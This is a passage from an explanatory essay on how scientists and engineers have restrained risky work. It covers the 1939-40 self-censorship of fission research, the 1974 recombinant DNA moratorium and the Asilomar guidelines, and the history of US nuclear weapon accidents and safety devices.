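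On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that the dates would show who had been first, but the journals would delay printing until they were certain it would do no harm. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back its future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr cooperated, although he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

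Joliot's group cabled back that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and Joliot said in a second cable that he would publish. Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his group expected nuclear power stations long before bombs. They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for that work. A mistaken American press release had also led them to think that the main facts were already leaking out. They also found it hard to believe that every laboratory would respect a pact that came, as far as they knew, from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics community. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal only to a letter that one American group had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart's fuller explanation is more convincing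 because it draws on the cables and on the French scientists' recollections.

Later in April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. If he meant this, he was in an assurance game, but Szilard's tentative letter and the missing cable had given him little reason to expect the others to hold back. The French also wrongly assumed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem. Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment.

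On 22 April *Nature* published the French paper, which estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their education ministry and War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

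### Physicists censor themselves

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral America kept publishing. A government committee on uranium did almost nothing about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they saw fit.

Szilard first asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold his doctoral thesis. Szilard recognized that withholding work did more harm to young physicists who had not yet established a reputation, and proposed paying them extra.

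A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Anderson and Fermi next measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, also asked him not to publish, and Fermi agreed.

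In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element, which would also undergo fission. Without realizing it, he had described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In June, however, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published their discovery of the first step. Appeals to conscience work only on scientists who know their results are dangerous, and McMillan and Abelson had not seen that their work had anything to do with fission.

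Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin solved that problem by having a committee judge the papers. As chairman of a subcommittee of the National Research Council, he asked journal editors to send him papers about fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the sensitive ones to only a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, and Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The German army was defeating France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any order from the government.

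### What the secrecy changed

The strongest evidence that the secrecy mattered is the German choice of moderator. Later in 1940, German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

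The secrecy may well have delayed a German reactor, but it is much harder to show that it prevented a German bomb. If the American figure for neutron absorption in graphite had been published, the Germans could have gone back to check their own graphite for impurities. However, Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, has argued that army officials knew purer graphite might work and rejected it as too expensive. If so, they would have learned little from the figure. Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have had to produce and extract plutonium on a large scale in the middle of a war.

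The secrecy also misled allies. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were still committed to deuterium, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice of moderator.

The absence of fission papers also gave a Soviet physicist evidence of the American bomb project. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. According to the bookseller Ptak, this important paper then vanished from public view. Early in 1942, Flerov looked through foreign journals in a library for responses and noticed that they no longer printed anything on fission. He inferred what the censors most wanted to hide, that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already obtained British documents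 on the subject. Breit's committee did let some harmless papers through, but evidently too few to hide the gap.

Weart lists nine discoveries that together showed how to build atomic bombs. Scientists published the first five and withheld the last four. The withheld discoveries included the calculation that a bomb needed only an obtainable amount of uranium-235 and the prediction of plutonium, both of which led directly to the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The restraint came late but still covered some of the most useful knowledge. It could not keep that knowledge secret for long, since anyone with the right equipment can repeat a measurement. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that after the war, scientists who had worked on the bomb argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They were right about the long run, but in 1940 Szilard and Breit needed a delay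 of only a few years.

### A moratorium in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave sticky ends and to join pieces from different species. They could then insert this recombinant DNA into a bacterium, which would copy the DNA each time it divided. They usually used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), strains of which live in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Nobody knew what would happen if a laboratory strain carrying genes from a cancer virus infected the people working with it.

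*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Paul Berg of Stanford came close to creating such a strain. In 1972 his group combined DNA from *E. coli* with DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer. The natural next step was to put the result into living *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg gave up the experiment after talking to colleagues.

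Berg's decision restrained only his own laboratory. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described techniques that made it much easier to join DNA from any two organisms. Other scientists began asking Berg and Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry foreign genes into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was "really shocked" that some of them were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had renounced.

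In July 1974 a committee under Berg published an open letter in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in postponing two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
- linking DNA from cancer viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

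They also advised caution in putting other animal DNA into bacteria, since it might contain sequences related to tumour viruses. The eleven signatories admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They asked for the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the following year.

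The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested the moratorium but all of them observed it, and Berg and Singer (1995) agree in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so the claim means only that no breach came to light. Even so, it is impressive that a letter with no legal force stopped the most tempting experiments in a fast-moving field for seven months.

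### Matching the barrier to the experiment

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers, journalists and government officials. The organizers doubted until the end that the participants would agree on anything. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research injured someone. Grace reports that his talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. The organizers had meant to present the final statement as their own, but participants insisted on voting on it, and an overwhelming majority supported it. Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter calling for the moratorium, voted against the statement.

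*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead behind barriers whose effectiveness matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. The estimates were guesses, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) later described the risk as "perceived" and "hypothetical". The statement still ruled out some experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, because no existing barrier seemed good enough.

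The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the field, turned these proposals into detailed Guidelines. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers of Asilomar, wrote that this took an NIH committee a year and a half of intensive work. The Guidelines appeared in June 1976 and set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which closely match the four levels of risk at Asilomar.

| NIH level | Risk level at Asilomar | Main precautions in the Asilomar statement |
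|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking in the laboratory; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
| P2 | Low | Also no pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
| P3 | Moderate | Also gloves for infectious material, filters on vacuum lines, and lower air pressure inside the laboratory so that air flows inwards |
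| P4 | High | Also airlocks, changes of clothing, showers, and treatment of exhaust air and waste |

Most of these precautions fail if someone is careless. Berg and colleagues therefore expected more from biological containment, which used host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and plasmids that could not easily move to another host. The NIH defined three grades, named after K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK1 was ordinary K-12 with existing plasmids or viruses. An EK2 system had extra genetic weaknesses and had to pass laboratory tests. For EK3, tests in animals and other natural settings had to confirm those results.

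The best-known weakened strain, χ1776, could not grow without diaminopimelic acid, which it needed to build its cell wall, and thymine, which it needed to make DNA. Researchers added both to the culture, but an escaped bacterium would rarely find enough of them.

The survival limit for EK2 was one in 100 million. In the 2002 edition of the NIH rules, *Appendix I. Biological Containment* requires the chance that recombinant DNA escapes to be below that limit under specified conditions, whether the DNA escapes because its host survives or by moving to another organism.

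A dense culture contains about a billion bacteria per millilitre. If someone spills 10 millilitres, 10 billion bacteria get out, and about 100 might survive at the limit of one in 100 million. Ten litres contain 10¹³ bacteria, of which 100,000 might survive. This helps explain why the Asilomar statement deferred experiments with more than 10 litres if the bacteria could make a harmful product. Physical containment multiplies the protection if the two barriers fail independently. If it lets out only one bacterium in a million, the expected number of survivors from the 10 litres falls to 0.1.

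The Guidelines allowed researchers to trade one kind of barrier for the other. Primate DNA might contain hidden viruses that could infect humans, so copying random pieces of it required either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host. A biologist without an expensive P4 laboratory therefore had good reason to want a better-tested host.

Weakened hosts also made adoption easier. The participants at Asilomar agreed to give these hosts free to any interested researcher, and a host that dies outside the flask protects the public even if the researcher is careless. The NIH (1976) could impose the Guidelines only on laboratories it ran or funded, though it expected others to follow them. Grace found that companies followed them voluntarily, and more rigorously than most universities, because the companies had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble.

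### No disaster, and no proof of prevention

In the late 1970s, scientists began to test the fears by studying whether weakened strains could survive in the gut and whether bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could infect mice with that virus. Overall, the results suggested that the danger was far smaller than the Berg committee had feared. In January 1979 the NIH revised its Guidelines to lower the containment requirements for work with K-12. *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*, by the NIH's director, deals with the further step of exempting K-12 experiments from the Guidelines. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them. By then, scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

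The moratorium shows that scientists were able to hold back, but it doesn't show that pausing in time can prevent a disaster, though people often cite Asilomar as proof of this. The decades without a disaster that followed show that the feared hazard was small or absent. If the risk without any safeguard (*p* in the formula from the first section) is close to zero, the number of accidents is close to zero whether everyone adopts a perfect safeguard or nobody adopts any. The record therefore doesn't show what the precautions would have achieved against a real hazard.

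Grace's answer is that the precautions would probably have helped somewhat. The weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers believed, so a dangerous gene would have had a better chance of escaping than the Guidelines assumed. How much precautions help also depends on the severity of the hazard. In her example, organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. This halves the harm if each escape causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would devastate civilization, it delays the disaster by about a month.

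The precautions did have one clear benefit. Fast progress had attracted scientists from other fields who had little training with microbes and whose habits shocked experienced microbiologists. After Asilomar, these scientists had to learn basic laboratory safety, which also protects people from ordinary germs.

It's harder to say whether the caution was a mistake. Berg and Singer accept that the scientists who saw no risk in 1974 were right. But a one-in-a-hundred chance of a new epidemic would have justified a seven-month delay, and most likely no epidemic would have followed in that case either. Grace found no strong argument for safety that the scientists of 1974 should have noticed and no strong evidence that they had been close to danger.

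### Self-regulation and its critics

Critics have argued that scientists held the conference partly to keep legislators away from their research. Berg and Singer list the avoidance of restrictive national legislation among its results. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose criticisms Grace summarizes, thought the agenda followed the experiments the participants wanted to do and neglected commercial uses and misuse. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, but the organizers refused to publish its view at length. Krimsky suspected they feared that a visible split would encourage others to take control. Critics also complained that the conference included no experts in public health and the environment, who had less to gain from resuming the work.

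Evidence of self-interest comes from the scientists themselves. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. Two of the signatories, Boyer and Cohen, had invented the main technique, and Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium.

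Scientists who wanted to avoid legislation still had to write rules strict enough to satisfy Congress, and the first Guidelines banned some experiments outright. They could also relax those rules quickly when the evidence changed, which is harder with a statute. The danger would have been greater if the evidence had been ambiguous and the safe course had been to stop for decades. Grace doubts that scientists so attached to their freedom would then have made protecting the public from an uncertain risk their priority.

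The public intervened most directly in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. The city council suspended research at the higher containment levels and appointed a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. Early in 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some additional precautions, and the council made this local law. The board's conclusion supports the Guidelines, but it also undermines the claim that only molecular biologists could judge them. In the same year a federal committee recommended national legislation, and Congress debated several bills but passed none.

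Scientists met at Asilomar again in February 2025 to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary, and new histories have complicated the familiar story. Most accounts trace the alarm behind the moratorium letter, which *Science* published in 1974, to an American conference in 1973. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* begins in 1971, at a summer school in Sicily where Berg and about eighty others stayed up until midnight drinking beer and discussing the hazards of genetic engineering. It also follows a European advisory committee that worked on the rules from 1975 to 1980. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* connects the Asilomar conference with the business that grew out of the same research. Much of the familiar version comes from the participants' own recollections, and *A Controversy On Tape* studies oral history and mythmaking in the debate. Such recollections can be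 unreliable, as Szilard's was when he remembered his letter to Joliot as stronger than it was.

Berg and Singer had already answered the complaint that Asilomar ignored ethics, writing that the organizers left it out deliberately because time was short and human applications seemed remote. Grace adds that the organizers also excluded biological weapons. Both choices probably made agreement easier, but they make the conference a poor guide to settling disputes about what a technology should be used for, or to dealing with people who intend to cause harm.

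### Why one agreement held and the other failed

| | Fission, spring 1939 | Fission, from mid-1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What scientists gave up | Publishing results | Publishing results | Doing certain experiments |
| Who asked them | Refugee physicists, by private letter and cable | A National Research Council committee, through journal editors | Leading biologists, in a public letter |
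| War | Approaching | Under way in Europe | No war between the main laboratories |
| Money | Early publication helped to win funds | The government left secrecy to the physicists | The main funder supported the process and enforced the later rules |
| How the restraint would end | When publication could do no harm | Later publication with the original date | A conference within months, then work behind barriers |

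A small field should make agreement easier, but the only two groups doing the crucial experiment in March 1939 failed to agree. Their small number did not help because the French did not know there were only two groups. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that the small number of researchers did help in 1975, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary consensus harder today.

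One defector also usually does more damage to a secret than to a moratorium. A secret is lost as soon as one group publishes it. If ten laboratories each have a 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that they all do is only about 35% (0.9^10). If the same ten laboratories agree to postpone an experiment and one breaks the agreement, there are still 90% fewer experiments. With a germ capable of starting a pandemic, a single experiment might be enough to cause one, so one defector could defeat the moratorium too. But biologists also feared smaller accidents, and partial compliance still reduced the risk of those, so each laboratory had less need to be certain that all the others would comply.

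In 1939 the approach of war alarmed the French physicists as much as it alarmed Szilard, but it did not make them trust his plan for secrecy. In 1940 the war persuaded American physicists who had rejected secrecy on principle to accept it, and it gave them a common enemy. Their agreement never had to include German scientists, because its purpose was to keep results from them. The biologists in 1974 aimed more ambitiously to include everyone, but no government was yet demanding recombinant DNA for a war, which helped them.

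Funding probably mattered less to the moratorium than people assume. The moratorium held before the NIH made the Guidelines a condition of its grants in 1976, which gave them force for years. But biologists knew that the NIH paid for most of their research and that the Academy backed the letter, so ignoring the letter would have been risky even before formal penalties existed. Joliot's group in Paris, by contrast, had a financial reason to publish, since it needed published discoveries to pay for its research into nuclear power.

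The two cases probably differed most in whether scientists could expect to resume the work safely. Berg's committee asked biologists to wait for a meeting and for better barriers, and at Asilomar they learned that they could soon have bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Someone who disagreed about the risk could still accept a short delay. Szilard could offer nothing similar, because a measurement cannot be contained once a journal has printed it. His plan protected physicists' claims to priority, but he could not tell them when they would be free to publish. Biologists who have since debated certain influenza experiments and mirror bacteria have faced a harder choice than Berg did, because some of them doubt that any laboratory could make the work safe enough.

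## Nuclear weapons: devices against accidental detonation

The physicists' secrecy about fission could gain only a few years. Once the United States had bombs, it had to store them, move them by road and air, and keep some ready for immediate use, any of which could lead to an accident. Engineers could reduce that danger by making bombs harder to set off by mistake. No American weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion. Other nuclear powers have published much less about their accidents, so the evidence here is almost all American.

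### Thirty-two accidents

The Department of Defense's official record, *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, describes 32 accidents. The term covers fires and conventional explosions involving a weapon, radioactive contamination, lost weapons and danger to the public. Lesser mishaps were far more common. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study which found that at least 1,200 American weapons had been involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

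Crews usually kept the capsule of nuclear material outside early bombs until they needed it. If the aircraft crashed with the capsule outside the bomb, the conventional explosive could go off, but a nuclear explosion was impossible. According to the summaries, the capsule was outside the weapon or not present in 14 of the 32 accidents.

From the late 1950s, "sealed-pit" weapons lacked this protection. Their plutonium or uranium sat permanently inside a shell of high explosive, which made them easier to maintain and quicker to use. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, began keeping B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy every bomber on the ground. Three of these "airborne alert" flights ended in the best-known accidents.

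On 24 January 1961 a B-52's right wing failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs of about four megatons each fell out as the aircraft broke up. According to declassified reports in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), cords pulled out the first bomb's safety pins as it fell, just as they would have in a deliberate attack. Its parachute opened and its battery came on, but one switch was still set to "safe", and the bomb landed almost undamaged. The second bomb's parachute never opened, so its main battery did not start. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also wrecked the contacts the switch needed to work.

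Eight years later Parker Jones, a scientist at Sandia, the government laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical and safety systems, reviewed a popular account of the crash. He concluded that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe (The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2013). He noted that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), and judged that this model was not safe enough for airborne alert (The Christian Science Monitor, *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*). The Air Force already had a programme to remove the cords from this family of bombs, but it had not reached these two.

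In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bombs detonated when they hit the ground. Workers shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States, and the Navy took until April to recover a bomb from the sea. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Clean-up crews removed about 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated ice, snow and water. The Department of Defense lists these two as the only accidents that spread nuclear material widely.

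### How to make a bomb fail safely

To produce a nuclear explosion, the conventional explosive has to squeeze the nuclear material evenly from all sides. A bullet or a crash will usually set it off at one point, which squeezes the material unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation produces almost no nuclear energy. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set a numerical standard for this. If the explosive went off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT had to be no more than one in a million. The weapon had to meet this standard through its basic design, without a separate safety device.

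Walske also limited the chance that faulty or damaged components would set off a weapon before anyone had sent the signal to arm it. The limit was one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and one in a million in an accident. If each of the 32 accidents had involved one weapon that just met the accident limit, the chance of a nuclear explosion in any of them would have been about one in 31,000.

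Sandia then had to work out how to meet these limits. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, says that earlier designers had relied on untested assumptions, for example that soldered joints would come apart in a fire or that a short circuit would make the weapon a dud. Tests showed that damaged wiring and circuit boards behave unpredictably and can carry current to the circuits that charge the weapon. Goldsboro had also shown that, for a bomb, falling out of a broken aircraft is much the same as being dropped deliberately, so a sensor that detects a fall cannot distinguish an accident from an attack.

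Sandia uses three safety principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation means enclosing the parts essential to a detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Switches called strong links control the only openings in the barrier. Incompatibility means that these switches respond only to signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. One strong link requires a coded input from the crew, and the other requires the motion of the weapon's proper flight. Inoperability means that the weapon stops working before its barrier fails. An essential part, called the weak link, fails permanently at a temperature the strong links can still withstand.

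Engineers estimated that a single strong link would fail to isolate the weapon in fewer than one accident in a thousand. Two links therefore bring the risk below one in a million, provided they fail independently. If one in a hundred of the events that defeat the first link also defeated the second, the chance of losing both could be as high as one in 100,000, ten times the one-in-a-million limit. The weak link helps because a fire fierce enough to defeat both strong links should already have destroyed the weak link and so disabled the weapon.

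None of this stops the conventional explosive from scattering plutonium, which is most dangerous when an explosion turns it into particles fine enough to inhale. If the explosive in a single warhead detonated, it could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one if it only burned. The weapons laboratories therefore developed an insensitive high explosive. Ordinary high explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive type has to hit at about 1,200. But the insensitive type contains only two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it is heavier and bulkier.

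Coded locks, known as permissive action links, instead prevent a thief or a disobedient soldier from using a weapon without a code. Sandia developed them in the early 1960s, largely because the United States was stationing so many weapons abroad. American missile submarines were an exception. As late as 1990, their crews were required to have an outside order before launching, but they could physically launch without a code from outside.

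### Who decided whether to install them

A safety system protects only the weapons that have it. Sandia developed its modern system in 1972, but the Air Force did not receive the first bomb with it until 1977. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a review that the House Armed Services Committee requested from the physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, shows the spread of both main safeguards.

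| Safeguard | Main danger it addresses | First in the stockpile | Share of US weapons about 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern electrical safety system | Stray current arms the weapon in a fire or crash | 1977 | 52% |
| Insensitive high explosive | A crash or fire scatters plutonium | 1979 | 25% |

If every weapon carried the same risk, a perfect electrical system in 52% of them would have left 48% of the original risk. The Drell panel called the system relatively simple and inexpensive, and saw no technical reason for the delay in installing it. The money had gone first to new weapons, and many old ones stayed in service without the system, pending replacement.

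Military commanders had always wanted weapons to be ready at short notice as well as safe. In a 1959 study, Sandia accepted that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because a completely safe weapon would be useless. Engineers and officers also disagreed about whether weapons needed much protection from their handlers. Sandia proposed sensors that would complete the arming of a weapon only after launch, which its staff nicknamed "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

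Sandia's engineers campaigned for years to get the old weapons fixed or withdrawn. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) recalled that his main job there was leading the development of a new design concept for preventing accidental detonation. The National Security Archive (2022), which obtained his history from the government, summarizes his account of the campaign. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter arguing that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft needed to be retired or refitted. Officials mostly stalled. Stevens's colleagues took a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to their briefings, and some senior officials were furious because they saw it as an attack on their management.

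A formal review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could predict how severe some kinds of accident would have to be to cause a nuclear explosion. According to a 1987 Sandia history published by the National Security Archive, senior officials reasoned that because no accidental detonation had occurred, they could order more studies and wait for better weapons. Luck could also have explained that record. Further studies identified four weapon types that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four types were still causing concern in the late 1980s.

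The dispute over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers, lasted even longer. Its W69 warhead lacked the modern system, and it sat on aircraft ready to take off at any moment. From 1974, experts warned that a fire during an engine-start drill might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. Stevens described how senior officials evaded questions about it. They were able to do so until Senator John Glenn took an interest, the laboratory directors testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* reported the story. In June 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off the alert bombers.

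Drell and his colleagues blamed the organization of safety reviews for much of the delay. An officer of the service that would use a weapon always chaired its safety review group, and most members worked for that service too. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons office had no permanent head for more than three years. The panel recommended independent "red teams" to look for dangers that the designers had missed. It also wanted designers to prove that a weapon was safe, instead of leaving critics to prove that it was unsafe.

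Rivalry with the Soviet Union helps to explain these choices, because it made yield and range seem more urgent than safety. But the United States could have put a switch in its own bombs without Soviet agreement, and its long failure to do so was mostly a failure of management.

### The W88 and the price of range

In 1983 officials chose ordinary high explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile, although insensitive high explosive was available. They wanted to keep the missile's maximum range with a full load of eight warheads, which the safer explosive would have reduced. They also thought the safer explosive would add little, because the Navy handled and deployed its missiles far from the public.

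According to the Drell panel, the Navy could have had the insensitive explosive in exchange for any one of three concessions:

- slightly less powerful warheads;
- a range shorter by perhaps 10%;
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

The panel also worried about the missile's layout. The warheads sit in a ring around the third-stage motor, which contains a propellant that can detonate. If someone dropped a missile while loading it into a submarine and the motor exploded, fragments might hit a warhead in several places at once, and the one-point standard would not guarantee safety. Using a propellant that is very hard to detonate would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4%. The Navy could also have avoided this danger without any new device, by loading the missile first and attaching the warheads afterwards.

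The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that in May 1990 Cheney called the W88 "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed". The panel, however, said that nobody had enough data for a credible analysis of whether the missile and its warheads met modern standards. Cheney's condition was important because safeguards are meant to work when somebody mishandles the weapon. The warhead entered service with the ordinary explosive.

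Drell and his colleagues also expected future arms control treaties to leave fewer warheads on each missile. With a lighter load, a missile could carry the safer explosive and propellant and still fly further than the existing version. An agreement with Moscow would therefore have removed much of the reason for leaving out the safer materials.

### The end of airborne alert

The United States stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert in 1968, after the crash at Thule. The Department of Defense attributes the decision to the accidents, the rising cost of the flights, and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. The United States acted without a matching promise from the Soviet Union. The decision came seven years after the same practice had very nearly caused a disaster at Goldsboro.

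Ending airborne alert removed a source of accidents, while safety devices could only have made those accidents less likely to end badly. Thirty of the 32 accidents on the official list happened before the end of January 1968, and two in the almost thirteen years that followed. Ending airborne alert explains only part of this improvement, because many of the earlier accidents involved transport flights, exercises or aircraft on the ground. The modern electrical system can't explain it either, because it was first installed in weapons in 1977 and its strong links don't prevent aircraft from crashing. The panel also noted that no American weapon had spread plutonium in an accident since the airborne alert flights stopped.

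An advance in technology made this restraint easier. Missiles took over some of the bombers' work, so the Air Force could stop its armed flights without giving up its ability to retaliate. But some bombers stayed on alert on the ground, which is why the safety of the SRAM-A mattered in 1990.

Later, retiring weapons also removed some hazards that refitting had not. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a mid-1990s assessment by an advocacy group, found that most of the Drell panel's concerns had gone away, in large part because the government had scrapped the older weapons. The group thought that safer deployment and a smaller arsenal were the simplest ways to reduce the remaining risk.

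### What the devices could not reach

Safety engineers must keep a bomb from exploding by accident while making sure it explodes when a president orders it to. Donnell describes the second requirement as exceptionally high reliability. A strong link therefore offers no protection against a deliberate attack, however good it is. A coded lock can stop a rogue officer, but it won't stop a reckless order that is lawful.

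The lock will also open for a leader misled by a false alarm. Leveson largely credits conservative engineering for the fact that past false alarms did not lead to a loss. But in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system created danger by wrongly reporting incoming American missiles, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, helped to contain it by judging the warning false. Accidents can create the same confusion. Sandia's 1959 study warned that people might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. It was not nuclear, but both countries had nuclear weapons.

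Routine procedures can fail even when a weapon is well designed. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly sent six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one base to another, where they sat unguarded for hours.

Devices also cannot limit the number of weapons. According to independent estimates, the world had about 70,000 warheads at the mid-1980s peak and has roughly 12,000 in 2026. Russia and the United States hold nearly nine-tenths of the current total. If the risk per warhead had stayed the same, this reduction alone would have cut the expected number of accidents by more than four-fifths.

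New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads and required inspections and data exchanges, but did not cover warheads in storage or short-range weapons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, but the two governments let the treaty expire without a binding replacement.

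The switches inside the warheads work just as well without a treaty, but the end of the treaty's limits allows either country to put more warheads on its existing missiles. If either does, weight and range will matter more again, as they did when officials chose the explosive for the W88.

### Engineering or luck

The weapons physicist Ray Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the nuclear safety record of American weapons perfect. Leveson credits isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, and cites Palomares and Thule as accidents without a nuclear detonation. But her explanation fits the dates poorly. Donnell traces Sandia's approach to the 1970s and 1980s, and 31 of the 32 listed accidents happened before the first weapon with the modern system entered the stockpile in 1977. The other happened in 1980, when a dropped wrench socket punctured the fuel tank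 of a Titan II missile in Arkansas. The missile exploded and killed one man, but its warhead, an older design, survived intact.

Earlier engineering still deserves much of the credit. In the 14 accidents without a capsule in the weapon, a nuclear explosion was physically impossible. At Palomares the explosive in two sealed bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion, as one-point safety is meant to ensure. At Goldsboro the last switch on the first bomb worked, but the crash turned the same kind of switch on the second bomb to "armed". If the battery had come on in a bomb whose switch had turned and whose contacts had survived, nothing the investigators described would have prevented an explosion. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later said that the country had escaped "by the slightest margin of chance".

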